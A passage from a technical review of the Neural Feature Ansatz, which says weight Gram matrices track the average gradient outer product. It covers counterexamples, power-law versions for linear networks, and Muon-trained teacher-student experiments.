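The theorem's right-hand side multiplies each gradient by the activations that enter the layer, whereas the AGOP multiplies each gradient by itself. The theorem holds for any weight matrix that multiplies activations, has no exponent to adjust, and takes a few lines to prove. In five-layer ReLU networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the right-hand side generally correlated more strongly with WᵀW at convergence than either the AGOP or the AGOP's loss-gradient version did.

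The researchers then constructed a case in which the ansatz fails. The target is 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, and all but one in 100,000 inputs equal (1, 1, 0, 0). The gradient of x₃x₄ is zero at this input, so the AGOP consists mostly of the first two directions. The network must still learn x₃x₄ to fit the rare other inputs. Because the coefficient of x₃x₄ is 50 times that of x₁x₂, the weights that represent it are larger, and WᵀW consists mostly of the last two directions. After a million training steps in a network with ten squared units, WᵀW had a cosine similarity of 0.994 with the theorem's matrix and below 0.068 with the AGOP.

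Such data are artificial, and Boix-Adsera and colleagues also explain why the ansatz usually works. They compared the two rules in recursive feature machines whose kernel depends on the inner product of rescaled inputs. In these machines, both rules sum the same outer products over pairs of training inputs, but weight the pairs by different measures of similarity. For addition modulo 61, the two measures were almost proportional (a linear fit explained 98.7% of the variance), so the AGOP was a good substitute for the exact relation.

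### Power-law versions of the ansatz

Defenders of the ansatz can answer that WᵀW is proportional to a power of the AGOP instead of the AGOP itself. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, proved this for linear networks. With L weight matrices, the AGOP for the network's input is W₁ᵀ⋯W_LᵀW_L⋯W₁. Gradient descent in very small steps conserves the difference between Wₗ₊₁ᵀWₗ₊₁ and WₗWₗᵀ. If this difference starts at zero for every pair of neighboring layers, one can replace the inner products one after another, and the result is

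AGOP = (W₁ᵀW₁)ᴸ,  so  W₁ᵀW₁ = AGOP^(1/L).

The relation then holds exactly throughout training. For other initial weights, the differences shrink as e^(−2λt) under weight decay, so the relation eventually holds. In a network with five linear layers followed by one ReLU layer, the cosine similarity rose from 0.915 before training to 1.000 afterward. Momentum sped up the alignment, and greater depth slowed it.

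For nonlinear networks, no single power of the AGOP is always proportional to WᵀW. Tansley and colleagues consider the target max(x₁, 0) + max(x₂, 0), with inputs spread equally over the four quadrants. Two ReLU units can represent it exactly, one for each input, with equal readout weights. WᵀW is then the identity matrix, while the AGOP has rows (0.5, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.5). Every positive power of the AGOP has unequal eigenvalues, so none is proportional to the identity.

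This example also shows that a high correlation can be misleading. The two matrices have a cosine similarity of 0.89, but their Pearson correlation, the measure that Radhakrishnan and colleagues used, is exactly 1 because adding a constant to every entry doesn't change it.

Adding a third unit with incoming weights (1, 1) and a readout weight of zero makes the ansatz hold here. WᵀW then has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), which match the AGOP, but the new unit does not affect the output, and weight decay would remove it. The ansatz is harder to reconcile with the example of Boix-Adsera and colleagues, because that example includes weight decay and they proved that for any fixed power, some data makes the correlation arbitrarily small.

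#### Different shares of weights and gradients

In *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?*, Kumar (September 2026) measured the gap between weights and gradients in another way. Kumar used exact updates of the Muon optimizer to train 50 ReLU units to imitate a smaller ReLU network, the teacher, which depends on only a few of 100 input directions. The table shows how much of the AGOP, measured by the sum of its eigenvalues, and of the squared weights lay in the teacher's directions after long training.

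| Teacher directions | Share of the AGOP | Share of the squared weights |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| 12 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

If WᵀW were proportional to the AGOP, the two shares would be equal in each row. The network's output depended mainly on the teacher's directions, yet at least half of the squared weights lay outside them. Muon may contribute to this because it moves the weights equally in all directions, including irrelevant ones. With 6 teacher directions and 50 units, only about 12% of each squared update falls within the teacher's directions.

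These results rule out simple proportionality in this setting, but Kumar did not test power laws. A power below 1 reduces the differences between eigenvalues, so it would narrow the gap. For a rough estimate, suppose the AGOP's eigenvalues are equal to one another within the teacher's directions, and likewise within the other directions that 50 units can represent. Taking the square root then lowers the AGOP's shares to between 0.51 and 0.56, still above the measured weight shares of 0.29 to 0.50. A smaller power would fit better, but the four runs would need different powers.

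Defenders can also point to the training method, which fixed the readout weights and used no weight decay. The layers therefore could not reach the balance that the proof for linear networks relies on. The weight shares also include the initial weights, which Radhakrishnan and colleagues subtracted.

### Correlation after training and the cause of features

A relation that holds at the end of training does not explain how the features formed. The features at convergence theorem, for example, holds at any stopping point, regardless of how training reached it. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between its two sides was low for most of training, then rose sharply to near perfect. Boix-Adsera and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the theorem's use for studying how features develop.

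The success of recursive feature machines shows that repeatedly applying the ansatz can produce useful features, but it is not decisive evidence for the ansatz either. When Boix-Adsera and colleagues replaced the AGOP with their own matrix, average accuracy over 120 tabular datasets was 85.2%, compared with 85.1% for the AGOP and 83.7% without feature learning. The two rules worked almost equally well, so we cannot tell from accuracy which one neural networks follow.

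The early-training analysis comes closer to a causal account because it derives the alignment from the weight updates. Beaglehole and colleagues also found that changes in the gradients contribute little at first, so the weights initially align with the gradients, not the reverse. Their fixed-step rule is an intervention, but it changes both the alignment and how much each layer learns, so it does not show that better alignment caused the better features.

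Kumar's interventions show that a network can learn features with little change in its loss. When only the first layer of residual networks with 4 to 24 layers was trained, using exact Muon updates, the average loss changed by at most 5% in almost all runs, while the alignment of the worst-matched teacher direction, measured as a squared cosine, rose by 0.38 to 0.53. The first layer can thus find the right directions while all the weights above it stay fixed. Ordinary gradient descent and Adam lowered the loss in the same setting, so the plateau depends on the optimizer.

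Beaglehole and colleagues note that predicting the alignment later in training would require following the changes in S. The infinite-width equations of 2022 already contain part of the answer. They write the learned weights as a sum of gradients times activations over all earlier steps, so without weight decay

W̄ᵀW̄ ∝ ∫∫ Σ Σ Δ(x, s) G(x, x′; s, s′) Δ(x′, s′) φ(x, s)φ(x′, s′)ᵀ ds ds′,

where s and s′ run over the training time so far and φ(x, s) is the layer's input vector at time s. The backward kernel here compares gradients from different times, whereas the AGOP uses only the gradients at the end. If the gradients change direction substantially during training, the weights still carry the effects of the earlier ones, and the two matrices can differ.
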